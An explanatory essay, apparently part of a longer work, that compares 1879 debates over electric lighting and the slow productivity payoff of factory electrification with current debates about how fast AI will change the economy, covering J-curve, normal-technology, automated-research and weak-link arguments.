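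The London journal *The Engineer* was harsher. In January 1880, responding to newspaper reports of Edison's carbon lamp, it called the lamp "a pretty toy and nothing more" in an article partly reprinted in the magazine's *January 1880*. It wrote that people had already made such lamps by the hundred and all had failed. Joseph Swan, an English inventor, had tried a carbon horseshoe fifteen years earlier without success. The journal predicted that Edison's lamp would not last half a year at four or five hours a night. It also ridiculed the claimed price of one shilling, since the lamp needed platinum clamps and a glass bulb pumped out to a millionth of an atmosphere.

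The Spectator had heard much the same news in December, but it noted that the reports gave no indication of the cost and said it needed many more details before forming an opinion. The year before, Higgs had said that electric lighting was still so new that one had to suspend judgment in many cases, though he expected it to come into general use eventually.

Parliament had to decide sooner. In the 1879 session, public bodies introduced 35 bills seeking powers to use electric light, according to Hansard. The Commons appointed a select committee under the chemist Lyon Playfair to consider whether towns should adopt electric lighting and whether gas companies should be free to supply it (Hansard, *Lighting by Electricity*).

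The committee's most optimistic witness was the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. He had told a meeting of engineers in January 1878 that towns would soon get their light from coal burned at the mine or from distant waterfalls. In his evidence he went further, saying that electric power could run the factories of whole towns and do any work that the most powerful steam engine could do. He calculated that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 26,250 horsepower from Niagara Falls and deliver 21,000 of it 300 miles away. The copper would cost £60,000, less than £3 for each horsepower delivered. The journal *Nature* called this "a fanatical view of the electric light."

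Thomson's calculation relied on the same principle as Edison's lamp, that a high voltage delivers a given power with a small current. A lecture reported in *Electrical Transmission And Storage* says his wire would have needed 80,000 volts, enough for a spark to jump about 12 feet through the air. At 8,000 volts, the same percentage loss would have required a hundred times as much copper, costing £6 million. Nobody in 1879 could handle 80,000 volts, but Thomson had shown that the laws of physics allowed long-distance power. Killingworth Hedges recalled in *An Electrical Central-Station* that in the early days of electric lighting people had considered it impossible to send electricity over a distance.

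William Siemens also prepared evidence for the committee. He had proposed using the power of Niagara in an 1877 address, and Thomson got the idea partly from him. Thomson stayed at Siemens's house in February 1879 while they worked on what they would say. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Siemens also had a commercial interest, because his family firm built and sold generators.

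The House of Commons ordered the printing of its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* on June 13, 1879. According to an essay in *A Plea for Liberty*, the committee dismissed the gas companies' claim to a monopoly of street lighting and recommended giving towns every opportunity to experiment. This was a sensible response to witnesses who disagreed, since experiments were cheap and could settle the matter. The committee reported four months before Edison had a working carbon lamp, which Schroeder dates to October 21. On October 27, Playfair wrote to Edison while traveling in America to ask whether the light was ready to show.

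### Who was wrong about what

Electric lighting then advanced quickly. The English town of Godalming got a public supply in 1881, with Swan's incandescent lamps and Siemens's arc lamps, according to Grace's Guide. Edison's station on Pearl Street in New York opened in September 1882 and served about a square mile. By then a second Commons committee had recommended that any town wanting electric light should need only a simple permission from the Board of Trade. The Spectator reported that the committee was already considering what should happen if electricity put the gas companies out of business. The Engineer had dismissed Edison's lamp, but its *This week in 1882* shows the journal admiring a 15-foot brass chandelier with his lamps inside 350 metal flowers.

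Preece's algebra was correct, but it covered less than he thought because he had treated one feature of existing lamps as a feature of all electric light. He later wrote rules for lighting houses with incandescent lamps, allowing one 16-candle lamp for every 64 square feet of floor.

*The Engineer* was mostly wrong about cost, because it priced the lamp as laboratory equipment and did not allow for how mass production would lower its price. Its point about durability was fair, since the filament in the newspaper reports was charred cotton thread, which Edison soon replaced with bamboo. Its argument from the earlier failures was weaker than it looked. Inventors now had mercury pumps that could produce a far better vacuum than was available in the 1860s, and carbon that burns up in a little air can glow for a long time in almost none. Swan had returned to his own failed idea for this reason.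 In a lecture printed in *Chemical News* in 1880 as "Electric Lighting", he reminded his audience that he had shown them a working lamp of glass, platinum and carbon two years before.

The optimists were mainly wrong about timing. The St. Petersburg Academy announced success at least five years early. Thomson expected distant waterfalls to light towns "before long," but the line from the Falls to Buffalo described in *Niagara Falls power line* dates from the second half of the 1890s and covered about 25 miles, not 300. Thomson also chose the wrong technology. He assured the committee that electric power would be safe because the current would be continuous and not alternating, and he was still recommending direct current for Niagara in 1890. Alternating current won because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for the customer. Thomson was still closer to the truth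 about the next fifty years than anyone who reasoned from the lamps of 1879, even though factories took decades to switch to electric motors.

### What an observer could have known in 1879

The obstacle to small lamps was a design choice, and the skeptics could have seen this, at least as far as the wiring goes. Ohm's law was more than fifty years old. Anyone who wrote down the formula for the power per lamp could have asked what would happen if the resistance R were a hundred times larger, and Upton was working through such ratios in January 1879.

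But they could not work out from the formula whether a high-resistance lamp would last. High resistance required a filament as thin as a thread, which had to glow white-hot for hundreds of hours, and no theory of the time predicted whether any material would survive that. Edison found out by trying one material after another. So a well-informed observer in early 1879 could have known that no law of nature ruled out household electric light, but not whether it would arrive in three years or thirty.

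That observer also had evidence about the rate of progress. Higgs answered the objection that electric light had been around for more than thirty years without catching on by pointing out that gas had spent even longer in the laboratory, and that the cost of electric light had been falling steeply. In figures he took from Fontaine, a given amount of arc light cost 0.06 francs an hour from a battery and 0.0042 francs from the newest steam-driven generator, about a fourteenth as much. Thomson had dismissed electric motors as impracticable in 1857, when strong currents still came mostly from batteries, but by 1878 generators had improved so much that he changed his mind.

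For AI in the 2010s, it is more useful to ask whether the obstacle came from a known law or from the way people happened to build the machines than to count its uses. Engineers had to custom-build every application, as Gordon complained, because they chose to train each program on labeled examples of one task. Much of that work became unnecessary when companies trained large networks on general text instead. The method behind those networks was published in 2017, four years before Gordon's lecture in Tokyo.

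The answer for robot hands is still unclear. Collecting better data on touch would be a change of design, but Brooks suspects that learning is the wrong approach altogether. If he is right, nobody yet knows what to change.

The other question is how fast the technology was improving, and in the 2010s progress in AI was uneven. The error rate in the ImageNet contest fell to about a seventh of its earlier level in four years, while robot hands with fingers hardly improved. An observer who applied Higgs's reasoning would have expected much more from software than from robots.

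### Where the comparison fails

Electrical engineers had a theory they could use to calculate what was possible before they could build it. Thomson could work out the thickness, losses and price of a wire from Niagara without having seen a power line longer than a few streets. Intelligence had no equivalent of Ohm's law, so nobody in 2015 could calculate how much data or computing power a program would need to run a hotel's front desk, or whether any amount would be enough. This weakens both the optimists' use of the comparison and the skeptics' position, because no one could show by calculation whether AI's obstacles were only design choices or something more.

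Edison also knew what he had to match, because gas companies sold light of a known brightness at a known price. Every customer wanted roughly the same product, so a 16-candle lamp that worked in one parlor would work in all of them. Jobs vary far more than parlors do, and a machine that can do one may be of little help with the next. AI is easier to distribute than electric light, though, since a company can copy a program to a million users without laying copper under their streets.

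The largest weakness is the choice of example. Electricity is famous because it succeeded, and people rarely cite technologies that had few uses in their early years and never gained many more. Even within electric lighting, Fontaine describes a rival that failed. Inventors filled glass tubes with thin gas that glowed when a current passed through, and tried them in mines, in powder mills and underwater, where one report expected the glow to attract fish. Fontaine judged the light too feeble ever to be of practical use. He was right about the tubes of his day, but improved gas-filled tubes came into commercial use in the 1900s. In 1877 these tubes and the incandescent lamp both had almost no customers, and nobody could have told from a count of their uses which would be lighting homes within five years.

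## The case that breadth will come but economic change will be slow

William Thomson told Parliament that electricity could run the factories of whole towns. He was right, but twenty years later electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Economic historians have studied this delay closely because it shows that a technology can work and have many possible uses, yet leave the economy largely unchanged for decades. People who apply this lesson to AI accept that it may become very broad, but they think its economic effects depend mainly on how quickly firms, workers and laws adjust. If so, neither the narrowness of AI in 2015 nor its greater breadth today is much evidence of when output will rise.

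### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, addressed this puzzle by comparing computers with electricity. In 1900, Edison's lamp and the first power stations were about twenty years old, as the first microprocessor was when David wrote. Only 3 percent of homes had electric light in 1900, according to a figure from David cited in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

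A steam-powered factory of the 1880s typically had a single engine, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

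Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, most replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners could now bring in power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 of these motors. A manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and put machines for related jobs in the same room. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but this saved little money because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

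The last step was to give every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-story plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could move materials through the space that the belts had filled. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

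The table combines Devine's figures for electric motors with the productivity data he used for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

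Output per hour rose by 14 percent in the first of these decades, 12 percent in the next and 72 percent in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something most of them shared.

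### Why the old factories lasted

David's main explanation for the delay was that replacing a usable factory did not pay. Suppose an old steam-powered plant makes a product for $90 a unit in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric plant would cut that to $75, but the building and machines would add $20, for a total of $95. A newcomer would choose the electric plant, because the total with a new steam-powered one would be $110. The owner of the old plant has already paid for it, so he does better to keep it until it wears out. Even when owners and newcomers choose sensibly, then, the better technology spreads only as fast as old factories close or new ones open.

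Devine reports that electric companies had more success selling to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power, few of which would write off working equipment early. A shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962.

Other things had to change too. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to individual motors. Architects and engineers had to learn to design the new plants, one industry at a time. Cheap power from large central stations became widely available only after about 1914.

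For AI, the counterpart of the old factory might be an insurer's claims department, with its existing software, job descriptions and approval rules. An AI tool that drafts letters for that department is like the motor that replaced the steam engine in Taftville. A new insurer could design its whole claims process around AI, as newcomers designed factories around electric motors. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay for office work, because a firm can reorganize a department faster than it can replace a building. It fits robots better, since many would work in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals designed for human workers.

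### What else happened in the 1920s

The surge had other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. According to David and Wright, employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, just as the new factories made reliable workers more valuable. Henry Ford's assembly line methods were also spreading, and firms were investing heavily in new plants.

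Britain shows how much these other conditions mattered. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this speed partly to Britain's late start, which let it copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, which was three times the rate before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American productivity grew faster partly because high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. Since similar electrification led to such different results, even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave its economic effect uncertain.

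### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute delays like this one partly to the time it takes to build enough new equipment to affect a whole economy, and partly to complementary investments. These investments also distort the statistics. When a firm's employees redesign its procedures around AI, Syverson explains, national accountants usually record the cost but no output, even though the new procedures are an asset that will be useful for years. If the same employees constructed an office building, the accountants would count it as output.

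*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) modeled the consequences. Imagine a firm whose 100 workers each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them work on new procedures instead, creating an asset worth 20 units. In the third year everyone returns to production, and with the new procedures they make 110 units. The asset is now an input, like a machine. Suppose using it costs the equivalent of 4 units a year.

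| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Measured productivity** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **1.10** |
| Actual output, including new procedures | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Actual inputs, including new procedures | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| **Actual productivity** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.06** |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, while actual productivity stays level and then rises by 6 percent. On a graph, measured productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

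Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for earlier information technology, mainly software. With their correction, American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, so official figures understated growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Growth in output per hour slowed by 1.5 points over roughly the same period, so unrecorded investment of this kind probably explains no more than a fifth of the slowdown. In 2018 they found only a small effect from AI, though it was growing.

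Syverson writes that productivity figures can stay too low for well over a decade, so slow measured growth does not show whether AI is failing or succeeding. Growth in the early years is about equally likely to be slow whether a technology will transform the economy or disappoint. Supporters of nuclear power could also have asked for patience, but it never became too cheap to meter, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. The size of the complementary investments is better evidence, because a J-curve can occur only if firms are spending a lot on reorganization.

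### A gradual delay or a threshold

Syverson cites David's work to support the J-curve. A commenter on Syverson's article objected that David had described a threshold instead. In the commenter's account, factories gained nothing from individual motors while the investment was building up, and the benefit came all at once when the old power system had worn out and the owner rebuilt the whole plant.

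American factory figures partly support the case for slow economic change. Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from under 5 percent to about 53 percent, and output per hour rose by 28 percent. In the next ten years, the motors' share rose by only another 25 points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent. If every motor had brought the same gain, the earlier period should have seen the larger increase. But many of the early motors turned shafts that drove several machines, while more of the later ones drove single machines.

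A late surge does not prove that there was a threshold. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after more than half of production has switched to it. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 20 percent and spreads along a standard S-shaped curve, fastest when 50 percent of production has switched. The average cost, in dollars, also falls fastest at that point. But as the average cost falls, each dollar saved is a larger percentage of what remains, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, when 53 percent of production has switched. Gradual diffusion can therefore explain why the surge came late, but not why it was so abrupt.

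Factories with group motors were already saving coal, losing less work to breakdowns and often paying lower fire insurance premiums, so the strict version of the threshold is wrong. A weaker version, in which the largest gain came when an owner rebuilt a plant, fits the evidence well. Owners rebuilt in different years, which would normally make a country's productivity rise smoothly, but in the 1920s good conditions for investment led many of them to rebuild at about the same time.

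If AI's benefits build up gradually, firms that adopted it early should already show small gains that increase each year, and a lack of such gains after several years would be evidence against the gradual view. If large benefits come only after firms reorganize past some threshold, disappointing trials in firms that have not reorganized are weak evidence about AI's eventual effect. It would be more informative to know how many firms have been designed around AI from the start and how well they perform. A threshold also means that a long period with little gain could end quickly, as it did in American factories.

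### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They argue that invention, product development and diffusion each have their own speed limit. Researchers can improve a model within months, but companies need longer to make it reliable enough for customers. Diffusion is slowest, because organizations and laws can take decades to adapt, and better models do little to speed this up.

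Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes endanger people. One of their examples is a program that the medical software company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors noticing the problem first. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully.

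The two also doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which was faster early adoption than the personal computer had. But most of them used it so rarely that at most 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

Critics reply that search engines, smartphones and social media are closer parallels to AI than the personal computer is, because people can use AI through phones and internet connections they already have. Those technologies took off within years. Surveys of individual users also miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. In software development, some firms now write little code by hand. These are good objections to the claim that adoption is slow in general, but weaker ones to the claim about dangerous work. Even there, the American armed forces already use AI widely, which suggests that competition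 can outweigh caution.

Another objection is that the theory is hard to refute if both fast and slow adoption count as normal, but its claim about timing can be tested. If AI transformed medicine, law and manufacturing by the mid-2030s, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that this takes decades. Their argument is less informative about the eventual size of the change, since slow institutions can delay a transformation without making it smaller. It also depends on people doing the reorganizing. If AI could do much of that work, the main source of delay would shrink.

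Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in a guide to their essay that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In November they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do whatever people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came into use soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become and when, not just how quickly it will spread.

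### Whether the delays are getting shorter

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner. This is the best evidence that future technologies will spread faster than past ones did. But the paper measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it well. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

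David's figures for the United States also suggest a shorter delay, though he did not trust their comparison of electric motors with computers. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 percent of factory power to 38 percent. Computers' share of the services that businesses get from all their equipment made the same climb in 18 years. But the computer figures allow for improvements in quality, while the motor figures only count horsepower. When David counted only the motors that drove machinery on the factory floor, their share grew by about 26 percent a year, the same rate as that of computers.

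Even if the delay has really shrunk, the possible dates for AI range widely. Edison's New York station opened in 1882, and the surge in manufacturing productivity began 37 years later, in 1919. The same delay would put a surge from AI in 2049 if counted from 2012, when neural networks took over image labeling, or in 2059 if counted from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the delay has shrunk in the ratio of 18 to 25, the dates become 2039 and 2049. David warned against projections of this kind. He thought the history of electric motors could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not whether or when a surge would come, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

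## The case that AI will move faster, and the objection from weak links

American factory productivity did not surge until 37 years after Edison opened his New York power station, largely because owners had to rebuild their plants first. AI might take less time, since it could do some of the research and reorganization that people had to do for electricity. The main objection comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who argues that total output is limited by the tasks machines cannot do, however good they become at the others.

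### Why AI might not follow electricity's schedule

Users get AI, and improvements to it, through the computers, phones and internet connections they already have. A factory owner who bought a motor in 1900 kept it until it wore out, but a firm that rents a language model can switch to a better one without discarding much equipment. Paul David's explanation of why old factories survived therefore applies less to AI software than to robots.

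AI can also help with the complementary investments that its own adoption requires. A language model can write the code that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. But AI cannot settle who is liable for its mistakes or make a manager give up a department, and such decisions may take longer than the technical work.

The third reason is that AI can do research, including research on AI itself, so better AI could speed up the next improvement. Economists have worked out under what conditions such a loop would raise growth.

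### Automated research and growth

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the fact that machines and workers currently need each other. A second excavator is of little use without a second driver. Firms can keep adding machines but not workers, so lasting growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2 percent a year. If machines could do everything that workers do, output would instead be

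Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output of each machine and each worker. Machines could then build more machines without waiting for people.

Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 40 percent of that output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows 15 percent a year. If researchers then double the machines' productivity, growth rises to 35 percent. If owners reinvested only 20 percent, growth would start at 5 percent, so its speed depends on both saving and productivity. Scarce natural resources would slow this growth but probably not prevent it. They account for less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that even with a 5 percent share, full automation would raise long-run growth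 more than tenfold.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Economists' estimates for the whole economy imply that 10 percent more research eventually makes technology about 3 percent better. That makes the economy about 3 percent larger, so it can afford about 3 percent more computers for research, which improve technology by another 1 percent. Each round of improvement is a third the size of the one before, so the gains shrink toward zero. Progress would keep accelerating only if each round were larger than the last.

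That may be true in some fields. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, assuming progress in those fields didn't depend on progress elsewhere. They also think automated research could cause a burst of progress even if the process eventually fades. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The number of virtual researchers that the chips in use could run has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might produce the machines that automate everything else.

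*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, questions whether gains in one field would add up in this way. A pizzeria might reinvest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but customers would eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza do not necessarily help with making hamburgers. The essay also cites evidence that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

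In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. According to Infobae's October report on a securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added in September, and engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

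In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, had completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Both companies' figures rose quickly, but they don't measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work on every project and staff used the time saved to do the remaining work, Anthropic could finish about 35 percent more projects, far less than one might expect from a 45-fold increase in code. OpenAI's 25 percent could also matter more than its 79 percent if every project needs both kinds of work.

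### The weak-link argument

In 1986, cold weather stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring on the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the failure of that cheap part destroyed the shuttle. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the O-ring. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI and concluded that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. In a later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrices are worth processing, even though computers can process them almost instantly.

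Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that a set of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs, that machines begin to do those tasks in unlimited amounts, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of any one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1.

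When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If the unlimited tasks made up half of all costs, output would double.

Jones's best-known figures are a 2 percent gain from unlimited software and a 19 percent gain from automating all cognitive labor. The first uses σ = 0.5. The second is much smaller than a doubling because it uses different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti note that workers receive about two-thirds of national income and assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which makes s one-third. They also lower σ to 0.3, so the formula gives 1.19, although they print 1.18. The blog Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay, describes cognitive labor as 50 percent of inputs. That share gives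 19 percent only if σ is 0.2.

The table shows how many times larger output would become under different assumptions.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labor, one-third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all costs | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If weak links limit output as strongly as a σ of 0.5 implies, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. An estimate of how much work AI still cannot do may therefore be a better guide to future growth than proof that it can do another hundred office tasks. Modest growth is also to be expected shortly before AI can do the last of that work, so it is weak evidence that growth will stay modest.

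Jones and Tonetti's most direct evidence for a low σ is the share of national income that pays for the use of computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have used so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have grown.

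### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed in the past. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several industries and judge how automated each one was in each decade. Across American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

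These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If automation proceeded at half the speed those judgments imply, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general conclusion that growth came from giving machines new tasks is plausible, but the exact numbers are uncertain.

The forecasts include a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In slides from May 2026, Jones updates the 2040 growth estimate to 13 percent. In this faster scenario,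 income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the model stops applying at some point before then.

Jones and Tonetti ran each version with different assumptions about whether machines could eventually do every task. In the slower version, the choice of assumption makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years, although the paths later diverge completely. Somebody living in that economy could not tell from decades of growth figures whether the last weak links would ever disappear.

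### More code, few more releases

Software development offers a direct test because AI has automated much of the coding and researchers can count the finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

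This roughly fits the weak-link argument, because a new release also needs someone to decide what to build, test it and approve it. With σ at 0.5, a 180 percent rise in coding would produce 30 percent more releases if coding made up about 36 percent of the cost of a release. On that assumption, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The calculation is rough, because 180 percent is the top of a range and coding activity is an imperfect measure of useful code.

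Slow reorganization could produce the same gap. Firms may not yet have changed how they test and approve software, as in the early part of the J-curve. If so, releases should start to catch up as firms adjust or as AI takes over testing. If the gap stays wide for years even in companies designed around AI, weak links are the better explanation. The downloads suggest that people's time to try new programs is a further limit, and AI has not given them more of it.

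### Replies to Jones

Jones's critics mostly accept his arithmetic but question the assumptions behind it, starting with the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. A review of many such studies gives an average of 0.3, while other estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines. But if σ were at the upper limit of 0.7, automating all cognitive labor would make output 2.6 times as large instead of 1.19 times.

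*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that such numbers come from decades when AI could do little, and that AI may change them. This is possible, but the objection does not show whether they would rise or fall.

Workers would also move into the jobs AI can't do. The 19 percent figure assumes that nothing else changes, so workers whose jobs AI takes over produce nothing afterward. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent with the same amount of capital. That is too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades it is more realistic than assuming that nobody moves.

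Coey adds that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because that would be most profitable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, they can't target research this way, because new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. The model also doesn't allow for AI making people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them, which might happen.

Firms can sometimes remove a weak link without automating it. Factories that switched to individual electric motors, for example, eliminated the work of maintaining overhead shafts and belts instead of automating it. Jones and Tonetti would count this as a new procedure for the same basic task, driving the machinery. Their model can include such changes, but its forecasts assume they will come at the rate set by past data. This is a serious weakness if AI makes it much cheaper to redesign a process.

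The largest disagreement is about how quickly the gaps will close. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, argues that σ no longer matters once no weak link needs human labor. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks.

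Jones and Tonetti expect some jobs to need people for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's forecast assumes that the rapid progress in software will carry over to physical work. Brooks's evidence about robot hands is a reason to doubt that, since machines improved much less at tasks that depended on touch. But if Bayesian Investor is right about robots, most of Jones's reasons for expecting slow growth no longer apply.

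Even with weak links, growth could be fast for a few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets σ at 0.5 and compares three scenarios for 2030 without estimating their likelihood. American output is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, partly because moving into other occupations is hard.

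Automated research raises output per worker by less than 1 percent by 2030 in all of these scenarios, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

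Jones himself predicted in his May slides that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### What forecasters expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues shows how economists, other experts and the public weigh these arguments. In its three scenarios for 2030, a capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do.

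| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Wash dishes as fast as people do |
| Rapid | AI does years of research in months or days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers | Can help in any home or factory |

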